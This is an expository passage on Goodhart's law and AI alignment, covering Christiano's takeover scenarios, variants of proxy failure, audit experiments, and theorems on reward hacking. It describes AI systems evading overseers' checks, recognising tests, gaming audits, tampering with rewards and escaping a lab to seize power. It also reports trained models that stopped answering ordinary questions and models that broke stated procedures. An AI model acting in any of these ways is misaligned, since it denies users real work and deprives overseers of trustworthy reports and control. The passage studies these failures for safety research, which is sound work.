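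Competition also offers some protection. One reader of Wentworth's essay argued that societies have evolved a way to deal with organisations that hide their failures, which is to let them die. A company that cheats its customers loses them to rivals. Likewise, residents left Detroit, and East Germans left for the West in 1989. Most bad organisations collapse long before they threaten anyone outside. However, this works only if people can see that things are better elsewhere. East Germans knew a good deal about life in West Germany, but if every city buys similar AI and judges it by similar figures, residents won't learn much by moving to another. Wentworth accepts a version of the argument, saying that market pressure can keep a field honest if a fair share of customers can recognise a bad product.

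### Using AI to repair the damage

Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last, because he thought people could use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage. For example, he expected them to reverse the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If he is right that society would either recover quickly or lose control almost completely, the long, ambiguous middle of Christiano's story would hardly take place. Shulman could imagine one exception, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control, and the world stayed divided between the two kinds of state.

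Shah was hopeful for a related reason. He somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because the scenario seems to assume that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now. People with powerful AI would naturally use it to think better.

Both arguments need AI whose help people can trust or check, as a commenter told Shulman at the time. The commenter added that if a somewhat aligned system can always build a successor that is a little smarter and at least as well aligned, then by induction people have to get only the first system right. The commenter found this premise plausible but called it a big assumption. It could fail if small errors accumulate. If each generation has a 95% chance of preserving what people wanted, the chance that twenty generations all do so is only about 36%. The odds are much better if later systems can also find and repair their predecessors' mistakes, but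 whether they can is the point in dispute.

Christiano agreed with Shulman about the obvious failures. Most ways of tampering with a camera pass through stages that hint at tampering, and a weaker AI could spot these and give a low reward. He therefore expected people to prevent the most blatant disasters for a long time, even if they eventually failed. But preventing those disasters would leave in place the faults that neither people nor their AI checkers recognise, while giving everyone good reason to feel safe.

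Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tries to estimate the probability that careful correction works. Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be *corrigible*, meaning to accept correction and let people shut her down, but the training examples contain mistakes. Interpretability specialists examine her internal workings, other staff set traps to catch bad behaviour, and a wise and cautious person is in charge. Harms asks whether this team could improve her step by step until she was fully corrigible.

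Harms reduces Wentworth's worries to three dangers. There is a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, a 50% chance that deception or hidden problems do, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms offers this calculation as thinking aloud. It treats avoiding each danger as independent of avoiding the others, but a team careful enough to avoid one may be better at avoiding the rest. If the same teams tended to succeed at everything, the same three estimates could give a chance of success as high as 30%. The calculation applies only to an extremely careful project free of politics and racing, and Harms would still call that attempt reckless.

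Wentworth objected in the comments that Yunna's training can't reward her for searching her own mind for hidden problems. It can reward only reports that look like the result of such a search, and these may be easier to fake than to produce honestly. Harms compared this with teaching algebra, where the teacher can't see understanding either. He argued that a student who solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room is surely showing some evidence of understanding. Wentworth answered that people who use something observable as a guide to something hidden are usually badly wrong about how the two are related. He thinks they would do better in practice to ignore such evidence.

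That reply goes too far as a general rule. A test can mislead and still be worth running, and researchers can measure how often tests miss a fault. Wentworth's narrower point about self-reports is harder to answer, because the developers would be rewarding the same statements they use to check on the system.

### How speed limits the number of corrections

Correction takes time, which is why the speed of takeoff matters to both sides. Suppose that the transition to very powerful AI lasts T years, and that it takes t years to release a system, notice a fault and agree on a repair. The number of rounds is then roughly

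N = T / t

If each round of correction takes six months, people get twenty rounds in a ten-year transition but only two in a one-year transition. A reader of Wentworth's essay argued that a slow takeoff still has a deadline, so people can still run out of attempts. The problem also changes as AI becomes more capable, so the twentieth correction has to work on a very different system from the first.

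Extra years help most with faults that are visible but hard to fix. If customers report a fault within a week, there may be time to repair it even in a fast takeoff. During a ten-year transition, people can't correct a harm that takes thirty years to appear, and no amount of extra time helps with a fault that nobody can recognise. AI that helped people find faults would shorten each round of finding and fixing them. But if developers also used AI to build stronger AI, they would shorten the transition too, and the number of rounds might not rise.

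In 2019 Christiano thought the important period could look brief because he expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the *singularity*, a period of explosive technological change. He wrote that if people in 2050 have a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure that captures a star's energy, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. So weaker AI could be in wide use for years before a much shorter period in which people either keep control or lose it.

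People also disagree about how much those earlier years would teach them. Commenters on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) accepted that there will be a first attempt at which failure is fatal, but argued that people can learn from experiments before it. Researchers can study kinds of misalignment that appear early, though the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems. They may also have time to get a lot of work out of safer AI before other kinds appear. A failure that appears only in systems strong enough to hide it would be the hardest to prepare for.

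### How much time people had left by late 2026

By November 2026, Christiano expected a much faster transition than the name "slow takeoff" suggests. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen.

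A transition that quick would probably count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test, since world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. His main short-term worry was that AI companies are automating their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

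Christiano had made a similar case a week earlier in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He said AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that "our brakes are not good enough" for that (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also described how people might fail to agree on what was happening even during an open conflict. If a government tried to shut AI down, someone in the street might be unable to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. In 2019 he had expected confusion because the damage would be gradual, but now he thought an AI system might create confusion on purpose.

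Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects more time. The disagreement is mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep improving AI research without much more computing power or data from the outside world. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put the same chance above 50%. Patel had recently moved towards the faster view. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

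These figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and Kokotajlo's is at least two and a half times Erdil's. But even Erdil's is far too high to ignore, and both guests agreed that society needs a workable plan either way.

### If most of the transition happens inside laboratories

If the faster forecasts are right, much of Christiano's 2019 scenario would not have time to happen. A city could hardly repair its crime statistics many times in a year, and companies and legislatures would still be adapting to earlier systems. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the takeover that Christiano now describes, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and overthrows the government. This is much closer to Part II of the 2019 scenario than to Part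 I.

The measurement problem would still exist on a smaller scale, because an AI laboratory also relies on proxies. It can score automated researchers on making a model learn faster or solve more mathematical problems, but it has no comparable score for whether the next model will do what people intend. Research on capabilities could therefore speed up more than research on alignment, which is Christiano's first premise applied to a single company. Christiano told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. This is Shulman's repair argument on a timescale of months, and it requires the laboratory's staff to decide whether to believe the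 results.

A laboratory has some advantages over a society. Its staff can rerun an experiment, compare two versions of a model and withdraw one without persuading millions of people who depend on it. But it has far fewer observers. Outsiders can't complain about a model that only the company uses, or switch to a competitor because of a fault they never see. Christiano doubts that current governance is mature enough to notice when things begin to go wrong. He also warned in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

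Even by Christiano's estimate, superintelligence would more likely than not take longer than a year. If Erdil's median is right, society has about fourteen years before full automation. That would be plenty of time for police forces, companies and governments to come to rely on AI they judge by proxies, and for people to learn which failures they can see.

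## The four variants of Goodhart's law

Whether people can see a proxy failing depends partly on why it fails. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that at least four mechanisms lie behind Goodhart's law. In a 2018 paper, he and David Manheim kept all four and split three of them into subtypes.

MIRI's announcement of that work, *New paper*, illustrates the four variants with height and basketball. A coach who picks players by height alone will miss the best player at the time, who was only 6 feet 3 inches tall (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up the sport (causal, with height now as the goal). People hoping to play professionally can lie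 about their height (adversarial). The announcement uses V for the true goal and U for the proxy, while the paper uses G and M.

### Selecting for lucky errors

In the **regressional** variant, picking the highest proxy score tends to select for favourable error as well as real value, even if the proxy is right on average. In the simplest model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. An employer who hires whoever interviews best out of ten candidates will usually get someone who is good at the job and also had a lucky interview. The same thing happens in *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it rates highest. The winner is usually a good answer that the reward model also overrates.

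Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is real:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, and the true value behind it averages half that, 1.09. For 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an average maximum of 3.24.

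| Options compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the search widens from ten candidates to 1,000, the shortfall against a perfect measure grows from 0.45 to 0.95, and the score overstates the winner's value by more. But the winner of 1,000 is still worth about twice as much as the winner of ten. With errors of this kind, more selection never makes the winner worse on average.

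Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general version for normally distributed value and error:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of any extra score is real. The fraction is never negative, though, so the true value must keep rising with the score. In their experiments with reward models it eventually fell. They concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or another variant was at work. (Heavy-tailed error can break the rule, as the theorems in the next section show.)

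For this variant, Garrabrant advises still choosing the highest score, looking for proxies that track the goal more closely, and using a second measure with independent errors to check how good the winner is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards typical values of V. In the example above, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking or the choice.

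Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In their example, the true value V is standard normal and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. An option that scores 9.5 almost certainly has a true value of −0.5, because a true value of 19.5 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an option that scores −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2. Correcting the scores therefore reverses the ranking and puts the better option first. But the correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which people choosing between AI systems rarely know.

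### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

People learn that a proxy tracks their goal by looking at ordinary cases, but strong optimisation leads to extreme cases, where that relationship may not hold. This is the **extremal** variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two types.

They call one type *model insufficiency*. The same rule holds everywhere, but people learned a simplified version that was accurate enough over the range they saw. Suppose an answer L hundred words long is worth L − 0.1L². For answers of 100 or 200 words this is nearly a straight line, so a reward model trained on them may learn that longer is better. The true value peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000, but that reward model would rate a 1,000-word answer above any shorter one. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and report that in other experiments optimised models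 wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The other type is a *change in regime*, where a different rule applies past some boundary. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit, which changes the link between measured wind speed and storm damage. Wadlow's height is another example, since it came from a pituitary disorder and not from whatever makes most tall people tall. In the formal model, V equals U plus one constant up to a threshold, and U plus a different constant above it.

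Suppose the relationship in the numerical example holds only up to a threshold score of 4, and that options above it have an average true value of −2. Only about one option in 430 scores that high, so the overall correlation between score and value falls only from 0.71 to 0.68. The winner is past the threshold 2% of the time with ten options, 21% with 100, and 90% with 1,000, and its average true value is 0.99, 0.89, and about −1.6 respectively. Someone who widened the search from 100 options to 1,000 would see the score improve by about as much as before, while the result went from good to much worse than a random pick.

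The proposed remedy is to optimise less. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, keeps only the top fraction f by proxy score, and picks one of these at random. If the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, the proxy overestimates the value of the chosen action by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 when picking from the top 10% and 1 when picking from the top 1%. The KL penalty in RLHF is a similar idea.

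Demski and Garrabrant point out a practical weakness. People have to choose f, and lowering it will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. A company under competitive pressure would have good performance figures to justify each reduction.

### Acting on the proxy

Regressional and extremal effects can arise when people merely choose among options that already exist. In the **causal** variant someone intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The police force in Christiano's scenario is an example. Crimes lead people to file reports, and officials add the reports up:

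crime → reports → crime figure

As long as nobody interferes, a low crime figure is a sign of little crime. If the police make the report forms longer, fewer people report crimes and the figure falls, but there is just as much crime as before, because reports don't affect crime in this model. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an *intermediary* intervention, since it acts on the reports, which lie between crime and the figure. An official who types in a lower number commits *metric manipulation*, like a teacher who alters grades.

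Their third type is an intervention on a *shared cause*:

mark on test A ← test-taking skill → mark on test B

A teacher who drills every student in test-taking may raise the marks on both tests. But test-taking skill then no longer explains the differences between students, so a mark on one test becomes a weaker predictor of the mark on the other. The students may be no worse off, or even better off, but the proxy has become less useful for any further selection.

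Causal effects can occur even when no one has made a mistake. A developer can use a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the map outdated.

Answer length can also serve as an AI example here. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length and quality share a cause, and a reward model may learn to reward length. Training can then make a model write longer answers that are no more informative. Tampering with the reward is a cruder case. In a small test environment called Rocks and Diamonds, the designers want an agent to deliver diamonds, but the agent can alter the reward function so that it also rewards rocks. The agent can then increase its reward without delivering more diamonds.

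Garrabrant suggests choosing among existing options by their scores where possible, because causal Goodhart can't occur if nobody changes the score. Where people must change the score, they should first check that it causes the goal, which requires an experiment or at least a good causal model.

### When someone else responds to the measure

The **adversarial** variant adds a second agent that has its own goal, W, and knows that somebody is using U. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which the person using the measure rewards the agent for a high score from cases in which the agent simply takes advantage of the measure.

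Their example of payment is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. In the causal graph the number of dead cobras handed in has two causes:

hunting → dead cobras ← breeding

Only hunting reduces the number of wild cobras. Before the bounty, nobody bred cobras, so the arrow on the right had no effect and an official could easily have left it out. The bounty gave people a reason to breed them. In the formal model, the payment changes the agent's goal from W to W + U, and the agent then looks for whichever cause of U is easiest to change.

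An agent can also exploit a measure without being rewarded for the score. Electricity markets in the United States once set prices with a known optimisation method. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how the energy company Enron could legally raise prices by choosing when to take power lines and plants out of service for maintenance.

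The 2018 paper has a formal model of this in which nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a ministry ranks building projects by estimated benefit, U = V + X, where V is the true benefit and X is the error. A consultancy draws up the list of candidates and keeps a project only if W × X is high, where W is the project's value to the consultancy's clients, negative if it harms them. The list then contains overrated projects that help the clients and underrated ones that hurt them. The ministry picks the top scores, which are mostly overrated projects, and every overrated project on the list benefits the clients. An auditor who checked the estimates one by one would find the usual mix of overestimates and underestimates.

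Garrabrant's main example for AI is a system that behaves well while people can correct it and pursues its own aims afterwards. Here U is good behaviour in tests and V is good behaviour in general. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models that exploit loopholes in real-world regulations without being instructed to, because reinforcement learning rewards outcomes that the loopholes make easier to reach.

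Garrabrant had few remedies to suggest. Keeping the measure secret may work against people, but probably not against a system much cleverer than the measure's designers. Another idea is to choose a goal so simple, and pursue it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything. Garrabrant mentioned this only for lack of a better idea, and warned that extremal effects would still make it disastrous.

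### What an overseer would see

The analysis here covers how each variant would look to an overseer who sees the proxy score of everything an AI system does and occasionally runs a proper check on the true goal. It also covers whether tests at low optimization pressure would have given warning. The sources don't answer either question, so the analysis is this reference's own. It assumes that the checks are accurate, which is optimistic for hard-to-check tasks.

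Regressional effects are easy to find. In the example with ten options, the score overstates the winner's true value by 1.09 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between winners, so checking ten winners would reveal the gap. Low-pressure tests also predict the effect under higher pressure, because on average half of the score reflects true value at every level. An overseer who learned this from weak systems could apply it to strong ones, as long as no other variant appeared.

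With an extremal effect, the same tests could be badly misleading. If the threshold is at 4, the overseer would have to run and check about thirty ten-option trials for a 50% chance of seeing a bad result, which might look like a fluke. At 1,000 options, nine in ten winners are bad, and the first or second check would probably find one. An extremal failure does the most harm if the first bad result is irreversible, or if people have stopped checking after a long run of good results. Model insufficiency is less dangerous than a change in regime, because careful measurement within the tested range might detect the curve before anyone reaches the peak.

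The problem gets worse when there are many separate developers. Manheim describes *accidental steering*, in which several agents together push a system over a threshold that none of them would reach alone. If the threshold is 10 and five companies each push by 3, each company tests only its own push and finds nothing wrong, but the combined push is 15. A slow takeoff creates these conditions because many firms deploy similar systems across the economy.

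For causal effects, the kind of test matters more than its strength. An overseer could collect data on length and quality for years and find only that longer answers tend to be better. A small experiment that pads some answers at random and asks experts to rate them would immediately show that padding doesn't improve quality. Without the experiment, the overseer would see the score rise while the checks stayed flat, and could easily mistake this for diminishing returns.

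The checks also have to measure the right thing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models that could not verify facts, and used stronger reward models to measure true quality. Average quality rose, levelled off and hardly fell. But one of the reward models used in training rewarded confident detail. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, models trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training.

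The other reward model rewarded displays of diligence. Models trained on it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they had largely stopped answering ordinary factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The share of questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one family of models and from 21% to 98% in the other. An overseer who checked only for invented facts would have recorded a large improvement.

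Adversarial effects can defeat both the tests and the checks. A low-pressure test gives people little reason to cheat, as in the classroom where questions are worth 2% of the grade. A system that recognises tests can behave well in all of them. If it can also predict which cases the overseer will check, the checks will find nothing, however many there are. Random checks are harder to evade. If an agent cheats 100 times and the overseer checks a random 2% of cases, the chance that none of the cheating is checked is about 13%.

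Wang and colleagues tested this too. They audited a share of answers during training, replaced the reward with the true-quality score for those answers, and penalized the ones that the reward model had overrated. With the expected penalty held equal, auditing 20% of answers worked better than auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large. AI judges preferred the trained model to its starting point in 71.4% of comparisons with 20% audited, 67.2% with 2% audited, and 66.6% with no audits.

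Another version audited any answer on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. It produced the best models of all the partial audits, at 73.1%. But slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits. The uncertainty range for that difference just includes zero, so this is only a hint that training had begun to favor answers that avoid audits. If the effect is real, it appeared in very small models within 600 training steps.

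Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Human institutions don't follow this order, because people can game a measure from the start. The order is more plausible for trained systems, since a weak system can't plan around its overseers. If it holds, society would first practise on failures that a few checks or a simple experiment can reveal, and would meet the better-hidden ones only later. A record of successful repairs would then be weak evidence that the next repair will succeed.

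### Disputes about the categories

A common complaint is that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure. In the normal example nothing collapses, since a higher score means a higher expected value at every level, and the measure was imperfect to begin with. On this view, the variant is only the observation that people who can't measure something perfectly can't optimise it perfectly.

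The complaint is right about the history. The money-supply figures failed mainly because institutions and governments responded to them, not because of random error. But the correlation between score and true value does weaken under selection. In the example, it is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, so the score is much less useful for choosing among the best-scoring options. Whatever it is called, the category also gives the overseer a baseline. Results that fall further short than noise can explain are a sign that something else is wrong.

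The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad matters more. The word covers cobra breeders, Enron, a student who asks pointless questions and an AI system that hides its aims. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves wrote that other agents cause trouble by way of the earlier mechanisms, so the category describes who is responsible more than how the proxy fails. Manheim later divided failures involving several agents into five modes:

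- *accidental steering*, in which agents jointly cross a threshold that none of them foresaw;
- *coordination failure*, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way;
- *adversarial misalignment*, in which one agent exploits what it knows about how another optimises;
- *input spoofing and filtering*, in which one agent feeds another false or selected data;
- *goal co-option*, in which one agent takes control of the system that another runs on or relies on.

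The division helps because the modes call for different responses. Better sensors might expose spoofed data, but they wouldn't prevent a disaster that five companies cause together while each behaves well individually. But the list doesn't separate gaming that a competent inspector would discover from gaming designed to survive inspection, and that difference matters more to an overseer.

People also disagree about which variant a case belongs to. One writer applied the taxonomy to people's use of agreement as a sign that they are right, and asked which variant applies when others agree with someone because that person is powerful. The writer chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again.

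Gao and colleagues treat causal effects as a generalisation of regressional ones, and expected the two to look alike in their experiments. By Garrabrant's test, however, which variant occurs depends on the method. Picking the longest of several answers a model has already written is selection, and if informative answers run longer, the longest will tend to be better. Training the model to write longer answers is an intervention, and may only add padding. The same flaw in a reward model can therefore cause different variants under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

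The loophole-seeking models are also ambiguous because a regulator sees them as adversaries, while the developer sees systems that optimised an incomplete reward and had no goal opposed to anyone's. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) argues that the gap between score and quality is a property of the proxy and doesn't depend on what the optimiser intends. That is a good reason to repair proxies even when nobody is cheating. But intention still affects detection, because only an agent that models its overseer has a reason to hide what it is doing.

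In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes classifying cases by what people got wrong in the causal graph. They may have the wrong arrows, the right arrows with the wrong formula, or the wrong idea of the random errors. Causal effects are mistakes about arrows, extremal effects are mistakes about formulas, and adversarial effects are one way for the world to change between learning and acting. This is tidier than Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, but it treats every Goodhart problem as a misunderstanding, and their windmill developer understands everything and still ruins the map. The two schemes partly cover different things, since Mateusz counts a failure only if people would have acted differently had they known. Mateusz's scheme may be more useful to an overseer deciding which experiment to run.

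Most of these disagreements are harmless, but a wrong label can suggest the wrong remedy. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure, such as reading each file individually, and then don't. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text alone whether a model had read the files one by one or in a single batch. The paper classes the failure as regressional, but also argues that it is structural rather than due to chance. If it were regressional in the sense of the simple model, picking the highest-rated answers would still improve behaviour somewhat. But if the text reads the same either way, raters can't use it to reward the models that kept their promise, however many answers they compare, so someone has to check the log of which files the model opened.

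## What theorems say about when more optimisation does harm

If value and error are independent and normally distributed, widening the search never makes the winner worse on average. More optimisation can do harm only if something in this simple model changes. Researchers have proved results about several such changes and conjectured others. Below, V is the true value and U is the proxy.

### Proxies that leave something out

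*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person values L attributes of the world, and V rises with each of them, but each also uses up limited resources. The person can describe only some of these attributes to the robot, so U depends on those alone, and the robot raises U as high as possible.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The company values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The company's proxy, U, is the sum of only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system moves resources evenly from the last two to the first two. V rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. At the end the attributes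 are at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and V is 14.1, lower than at the start. U rises from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so anyone watching only the proxy would see progress throughout.

The loss is modest here because no attribute can fall below zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Write C(s) ≤ 0 for the states s that the available resources allow. The theorem requires that, for every level v, the set

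{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v }

is *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any v, however low, full optimisation of a proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings V down to v or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, some incomplete proxy allows the robot to raise U as far as possible while V keeps returning to an acceptable level.

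The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states in which V is at least v, which exists by compactness. From there the robot can raise U further by slightly reducing the omitted attribute and increasing one that the proxy counts. Every state with a higher U has V below v, so a robot that keeps raising U must leave the set of acceptable states.

The assumption that the proxy never changes is the one most likely to fail for real AI systems, because companies revise their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result for cases where people revise the proxy in time.

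### How rarely a proxy is safe for every behaviour

Another approach is to ask whether a proxy could be safe no matter how an AI system searched for a high score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this for *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

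U(π) > U(π′) but V(π) < V(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would look like an improvement but would actually make things worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean. But if the robot can also act at random, the same proxy ranks some policies the wrong way round. It prefers a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, to one that always cleans the kitchen. The first averages 0.5 points on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner, while the second scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner.

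The general theorem covers settings with finitely many situations and actions, and any set of policies that contains an *open set*. This means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and both are *non-trivial* (neither gives every policy the same value), they must rank all its policies identically. So when the true reward is non-trivial, any non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently is hackable.

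The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. Each term is the average number of times the policy takes an action in a situation, with later occasions counting for less, multiplied by the reward for taking that action there. U and V are therefore both linear functions of the same counts. Unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other. Any open set of policies includes policies that differ by such a change. The result also holds for only the policies that already score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because those sets contain open sets too.

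For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, two linear functions rank the policies in the same order or in reverse order, unless one of them is constant, so a non-trivial proxy can't be merely coarser than the true reward. The same paper proves that, on large sets of policies, an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of how the world works will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. Even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that it avoids this error.

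The open-set assumption probably fails for large language models. Such a model can meet far more contexts than it has parameters, so the policies it can represent form something like a thin sheet, with no volume, in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without an open subset allow safe proxies and others don't, but nobody has a way to tell which kind a given model has.

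A larger limitation is that a hackable proxy may never cause any trouble. One bad pair of policies is enough to make it hackable, even if the difference in value is tiny or training would never find either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser one that starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference:

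V(best policy by U) < V(reference policy)

On this definition, a proxy that delivers half of the possible benefit is acceptable. The definition is closer to what people worry about in practice, but checking whether it holds requires measuring V for both policies.

### Rare, enormous errors

Whether strong optimisation helps can also depend on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. Errors are **heavy-tailed** if large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential function, or in symbols, if for every s > 0

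e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

where X = U − V is the error. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while changes in share prices are a standard example of heavy tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between proxy and goal changes as selection narrows to the options with the highest proxy scores. Further optimisation becomes useless under their *weak* Goodhart's law and harmful under the *strong* one, and they prove that the tail of the proxy's error determines which applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: the correlation falls to zero in the weak case and becomes negative in the strong one, and the problem worsens as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's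 law*, relax an independence assumption made in earlier work. In the benign case, the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation continues to help. These proofs cover particular families of distributions, so comparing tails is a useful guide but not a universal law.

If value V and error X are independent, selecting for a high score can't push the average of V below its starting level, because a higher V always makes any given score easier to reach. Stronger selection can at most undo earlier gains. The result can be worse than no optimisation only if error and value are dependent, as when a robot raises its score by using up something the proxy omits.

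The KL penalty in RLHF discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, near which the reward model is hoped to be fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may not be enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a reward model overrates one rare kind of answer by t points and rates everything else correctly. The overrated answers are really of average quality. Training raises their probability from q to p = 1/t, which increases the average score by about one point and leaves the average true value unchanged. The divergence is

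KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and it depends on how rare the answers were to begin with. In the heavy-tailed case below, q = 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case, q = e^(−t²/2), which is roughly how quickly a normal distribution falls off.

| Size of the error, t | Probability after training | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
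| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 500 |

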